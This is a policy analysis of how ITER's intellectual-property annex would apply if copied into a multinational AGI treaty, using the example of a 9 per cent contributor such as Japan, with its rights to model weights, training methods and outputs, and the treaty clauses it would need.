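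Suppose the United States contributes 52 per cent of an allied project, Japan 9 per cent and other allies 39 per cent. They copy the ITER Agreement and replace "fusion" with "AI". An American company does most of the training under a contract with the US domestic agency. Japan provides money, chipmaking materials and some engineers. The United States gets more votes, posts and contracts than Japan, but Japan gets licences on the same terms as every other member.

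### Five things Japan might want

| Item | Status under ITER's rules | What Japan could claim |
|---|---|---|
| The company's existing model and code | Background, mostly secret | Best efforts towards a paid licence or a sale, perhaps as hosted access |
| Weights trained by the project | Generated, as long as they are secret | Free licence for public AI research; commercial licence at a price; a copy only arguably |
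| Documented training methods | Generated | The same licences as for the weights |
| Engineers' unwritten skill | Uncovered | Nothing, except what its own staff learn |
| The model's outputs | Generated if made in the project's own work, otherwise uncovered | A licence to the project's own results; nothing from customers' results |

For the company's existing model, the United States would only have to try to arrange a paid licence or "supply the same items" for Japan's public research. Selling Japan hosted access at the price other customers pay would probably be enough, and Japan can already buy that. ITER's more generous rule for background patents would rarely help. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets because they do not want to reveal crucial technical information.

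Japan would have stronger rights to weights that the project trains itself. Weights stored on a guarded server are both documented and secret, so they meet the IP Annex's test for confidential know-how. Japan would therefore get an irrevocable, free licence to use them in publicly sponsored AI research programmes, and could sub-license them to any Japanese laboratory in such a programme.

It is less clear whether the licence includes a copy of the weights. Article 2.2 of the annex, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires members to ensure "access" to intellectual property generated under their contracts. Japan could argue that access to weights means having the file, and the United States could reply that sending requests to a server is also access. ITER's negotiators had no reason to settle this, since nobody can use a patent or a drawing without seeing it.

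Japan would do better if the project's central organisation employed the engineers who trained the model. ITER's rules for the organisation's own inventions would then give Japan a free licence for private as well as public AI research, and a commercial licence not limited to one field.

Once written down, training methods come under the same rules as the weights. These would include code, procedures for cleaning data and records of failed training runs. The United States would have to notify Japan of them, but the rules set no deadline, so it could send the details after the next model had made them obsolete.

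The rules don't cover an engineer's feel for when a training run is going wrong. Japan could acquire some of this know-how by sending staff to the central organisation. If the organisation employed 1,000 people and divided the posts strictly by contribution, about 90 would be Japanese. But if the company did the difficult work in its own offices, those 90 people might see little of it.

Whether ITER's rules would cover a model's output depends on who is using the model and why. If the company's engineers ask it to design a better cooling system for the project's data centre, they are carrying out the treaty, so Japan gets a licence to the design if the law protects it. But if an American drug company later uses the finished model as an ordinary customer and finds an antibiotic, Japan has no claim to it. Much of AGI's value would probably come from customers' results like this one, which ITER's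 rules would not require anyone to share.

### Does anyone own the weights?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author. Researchers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Weights also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright law excludes procedures.

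Henderson and Lemley acknowledge a respectable argument on the other side. Copying a program's machine code infringes copyright even though people cannot read it, and someone who downloads a model copies its weights in full. In Europe, developers might also rely on a separate right that protects investment in databases, according to *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent on the matter, although 17.8 per cent of the top 500 models it examined had custom licences that restrict their use.

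If copyright does not apply, such restrictions bind at most the people who agreed to them. Governments could still promise each other copies of the weights, and the annex's definition of confidential information would cover the weights as long as they stayed secret.

If the weights leaked, they would no longer be confidential, so they might stop counting as intellectual property and become "Information", which the annex defines to include documented data. Article 3 lets every member reproduce and publicly distribute Information from the project for non-commercial uses. A rule meant for fusion reports could therefore allow Japan, for example, to publish an AGI's leaked weights. The United States could dispute that reading, but negotiators should still change the wording.

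Writers and publishers may also have claims over the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the US copyright statute does not settle whether weights are a "copy" of the works in the training data. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that they are, because the weights are a stable file from which people can sometimes reconstruct the original works, even if a filter normally hides them. If courts accepted that, a newspaper might sue over Japan's copy as well as the company's. A licence from the United States would not protect Japan, because the United States cannot license the newspaper's rights. Japanese law would probably govern a copy in Japan, so each ally would have to check its own law.

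### Other places where the rules do not fit

ITER's negotiators could limit the free licence to fusion research because people broadly agree on what that is. AI research is harder to separate from the uses of AI. A public laboratory in Kyoto that studies how the model reasons is doing AI research, while a cancer laboratory that uses the model to design drugs is doing medicine. If the free licence excludes the cancer laboratory, Japan cannot use the weights for most of the things that make AGI valuable. But a licence covering every publicly funded use would extend to schools, hospitals, tax offices and perhaps the army.

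Military use is a separate problem, because ITER members may use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes. If an AGI treaty had the same clause, the American armed forces could not use a model for which their government had paid 52 per cent, and neither the United States nor most of its allies would sign such a treaty.

ITER's research licences are irrevocable, which would matter much more if a licence came with a copy of a model's weights. If a factory uses a patented process without permission, a court can order it to stop and inspectors can check that it has, but someone with a copy of the weights can keep running them in secret. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that once many people hold a capable model, recalling it becomes practically impossible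 if a safety problem emerges.

An irrevocable licence could also conflict with domestic law. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires certain developers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the model's ability to label its output as AI-made. A Californian developer could not comply if its licence to Japan were irrevocable. Even if the developer could revoke the licence, Japan would still have a copy of the weights.

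The rules are hardest to apply to a model built on an earlier one. Suppose the company brings a model in which one weight is 0.40, and further training by the project changes it to 0.43. The company could argue that the project generated only the 0.03. Japan would then have a free licence to billions of small changes, which are useless without the original weights.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* treats a model adapted in this way as a derivative work of the earlier model and of the new data. The IP Annex defines improvements to include derivative works, but has no rule for an improvement that cannot work alone. Its co-ownership rule covers inseparable work that several members create together, but here the company finished its part before the project began.

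A company that understood this would do the most expensive training just before signing the contract, so that most of the model counted as background. The project could avoid the problem by training from scratch, but it would have to pay again for work the company had already done.

### What proposals for AI projects offer members

Dennis and colleagues describe three ways for countries to share the benefits of AI:

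- Resources for building AI, including computing power, data, skilled people and information about training methods
- Access to finished systems, through applications, hosted models or published weights
- Money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or tax revenue

They write mainly about low- and middle-income countries, and some of the obstacles they describe, such as unreliable internet, would hardly affect Japan. But they point out that one resource is often of little use without the others. Training methods would help Japan only if it had enough chips and experienced engineers to apply them. Money is more flexible, but Japan could not use it to buy weights if nobody would sell them.

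*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban training above a set amount of computing everywhere else. The consortium would distribute benefits "equitably", starting with scientific breakthroughs such as medical treatments, after checking that they were safe to release. Every member could have each discovery, since sending it to one more country costs little or nothing. Later, members would share the economic gains from more general systems.

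Equitable benefits would not include the research itself. MAGIC would vet its work before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would have good reason to join "even if they are not given access to MAGIC's internal research". Japan would get the antibiotic, which it would not get under ITER's rules, but not the weights or the training methods. MAGIC's scientists would risk prison for disclosing classified information and could not work on similar projects after leaving, so Japanese engineers could not use what they had learned when they went home.

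The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues comes closer to ITER's rules. It proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build advanced AI without the United States or China, and cites ITER and Intelsat among its precedents. Members would share jointly developed intellectual property, including industrial secrets, while protecting what each member brought to the project. They could expect guaranteed, cheap access to the models.

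But the blueprint does not promise equal rights. It describes some collaborations in which every member has the licensing rights and others in which benefits depend on contributions. The founders would also decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or publish them. The memo assumes licensing only for illustration. The plan therefore leaves open whether a 9 per cent contributor would receive the weights, even though it was written to free countries from dependence on American AI.

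### The case for equal access to weights and methods

Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model depends on how many people use it in each country, while the cost of training it does not. If Japan got a copy, it would pay for its own chips and electricity to run it, and the United States would still have its model.

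Allies also need the model's weights if they are to be independent. A foreign provider can cut off service or withhold its best versions, and its values shape every application built on the model. If a tax authority relies on a foreign model that stops working, citizens cannot switch to another authority the way a company can often switch suppliers. With the weights and training methods, an ally such as Japan could keep its services running and begin work on a successor model.

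American companies would object that cheap copying destroys the value of being the only supplier. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, notes that a competitor with stolen weights can serve the model at negligible extra cost and eliminate the developer's advantage. Under an equal-access treaty, Japanese companies might do the same legally.

Supporters can reply that commercial users would pay for a licence, and that a model is of limited use without chips. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to figures from Abecassis and colleagues. The other six G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 between them, so with identical weights they could have run far fewer copies of a model. This is a good reply for now, but allies that got the weights for free would have a strong reason to buy more chips.

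The risk of theft is a more serious objection to sharing weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the first defence for weights is to limit access to people who need it, for only as long as they need it. Sending a copy to every ally would widen access, especially if each ally could sub-license the weights to its own laboratories.

The reply is that developers already put weights on rented hardware and in shared data centres around the world to run their models, a stage that *CloakLM* identifies as high risk. A few well-guarded government sites might add less danger than a company's ordinary commercial network. That could be true if every ally guarded its copy well, but a thief would need only one weak site.

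### The case for guaranteed hosted access

Allies mostly want to use the model, and hosted access lets them do so without creating more copies of the weights that could be stolen. It also gives them each new version, while a copy of the weights would become outdated. The host can stop a user who tries to design a weapon, and can limit how far anyone modifies the model. A treaty could guarantee each ally a fixed amount of computing capacity and the same versions that American customers get, and list the only reasons for suspending access.

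The obvious objection is that whoever controls the servers could break the guarantee. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries could come to depend on hosted AI for public services, and that leading states could then threaten to withdraw it unless those countries adopted certain policies.

A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring six months' notice and placing some of the servers in allied countries. Each ally could also keep an open-weight model as a backup. These measures would probably be enough for a hospital or a tax office, which would have time to switch, but they would not be enough for armed forces that might need the model during a dispute with its host.

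Each request to a hosted model also costs money to serve. When chips are scarce, the United States might serve its own users first, as some White House officials wanted with Mythos. The simplest answer is for allies to own part of the computing capacity. Japan's 9 per cent share could buy 9 per cent of the computing time, which the treaty would reserve for Japan even when American demand was high.

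Hosting also does not completely protect the developer's exclusivity. A user can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it, which may produce a working substitute, according to *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026). Developers forbid this in their terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would always enforce those terms. But imitation takes many requests, which the host can watch for, and the answers do not reveal how the original was trained. An ally that imitated the model would still get much less than if it had the weights.

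### The case for American discretion

Nobody will know exactly what an AGI can do until it exists. A government that promised the weights in advance might find that it had promised its allies a weapon, with no way to take it back. If it kept the decision for itself, it could wait for the test results and react to a dangerous discovery within days. The argument is stronger because weights are easy to copy, so every recipient could make more copies.

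Discretion also preserves American bargaining power. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States may use access to AI to win support for its security practices and export controls. The United States would have less to offer an ally that already held the weights. An honest refusal to promise anything might also be kinder than the wartime promises to Britain, which Attlee relied on until Congress overrode them.

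A defender of discretion would argue that Japan has reason to pay 9 per cent for something the United States could refuse to give it, because a rival project would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they advise caution about these figures. They also accept that a rival project would in practice need American chips. Japan might reasonably prefer uncertain access to an American model over paying a large share of the bill for a weaker one. It might equally decide to keep its 9 per cent and buy hosted access like any other customer.

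Allies would also object that they could not plan around a decision that might change at any time. The reply is that the United States would rarely abuse its discretion, because it would lose customers, partners and supplies of chipmaking equipment. That is less reassuring after the order of June 2026, which made no exception for allies. Washington was hurrying to deal with another matter and harmed Japan without being hostile to it.

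Finally, exclusivity may not last long enough to be worth protecting. If open-weight models are only about four months behind, refusing to share a two-year-old model achieves little. Defenders of discretion can answer that a four-month lead might be decisive if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development. This is the strongest reason to limit who holds the newest weights, but it hardly applies to older ones.

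A delay could therefore narrow the disagreement. Allies would get hosted access to the newest model at once, and its weights and training methods a year later. By then the United States would have gained most of the commercial advantage, and testers would know more about the dangers. If the allies lost hosted access, they would still have the weights of older models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after a year, so the treaty would need an exception for such models, and the United States could not be the only one to decide when it applied.

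### The clauses an ally would need

Copying ITER's text would leave Japan with licences it might be unable to use. To turn them into access, its negotiators would need to change most of the important rules:

| Subject | ITER's rule | What Japan would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Intellectual property and documented information | Weights, code, training methods and test results by name, whether or not copyright protects them |
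| Delivery | Notice and details, with no deadline | A working copy by a fixed date |
| Permitted uses | Free for publicly sponsored fusion research | A list of free uses, including public services and defence, and a price formula for commercial ones |
| Skills | Uncovered | Posts on the teams that train the models, and freedom to use the skills at home |
| Later models | Inventions made while the country is a member | Each new model while Japan keeps paying, and continued use of earlier copies if it leaves |
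| Disputes | Mediation, with arbitration only by consent | Binding arbitration, with a temporary ruling within days |

The delivery clause would have to cover security, or the United States could delay delivery for years by calling Japan's facility unsafe. The members should agree on a security standard before anyone pays and let independent inspectors decide whether each site meets it. In return, Japan would have to accept inspections and limits on sub-licensing. A right to pass the weights to every university in a public programme would be very hard to reconcile with any serious security standard.

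Members need a firm right to background technology in place of a best-efforts commitment. Before joining, the company would agree to license whatever members needed to run, adapt and retrain the project's models, including any earlier model on which they were based. An early cut-off date for background technology would stop the company from doing the expensive training just before signing and calling the result background.

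The company would want payment, and it would be reasonable for Japan to contribute. If the company asked for $4.8 billion to license all the allies, and they split the bill in proportion to their contributions, Japan, with 9 of the allies' 48 percentage points, would pay $900 million. If the company refused to license at any price, the project could hire another developer or train from scratch. The company should also promise to defend members against copyright claims over its training data, since it chose the data.

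The most important change would be to the export exception. Under ITER's version, the United States could accept Japan's funding for five years and then ban the export of weights without breaking the treaty.

Japan would want Congress to approve the transfers in the same law that approved the project. After that, the United States could suspend deliveries only for reasons listed in the treaty, such as a theft from the Japanese site or an attempt to pass the weights to another country. Each suspension would end after 90 days unless arbitrators extended it. Japan would keep its hosted access during a suspension and get its money back for any model it never received.

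Even this would not stop Congress from blocking delivery, because American courts generally apply a newer statute over an older treaty when the two conflict. Japan could win its arbitration and still not get the weights, so it should pay in instalments, each due only after the previous model has arrived and Japanese engineers have run it on their own servers.
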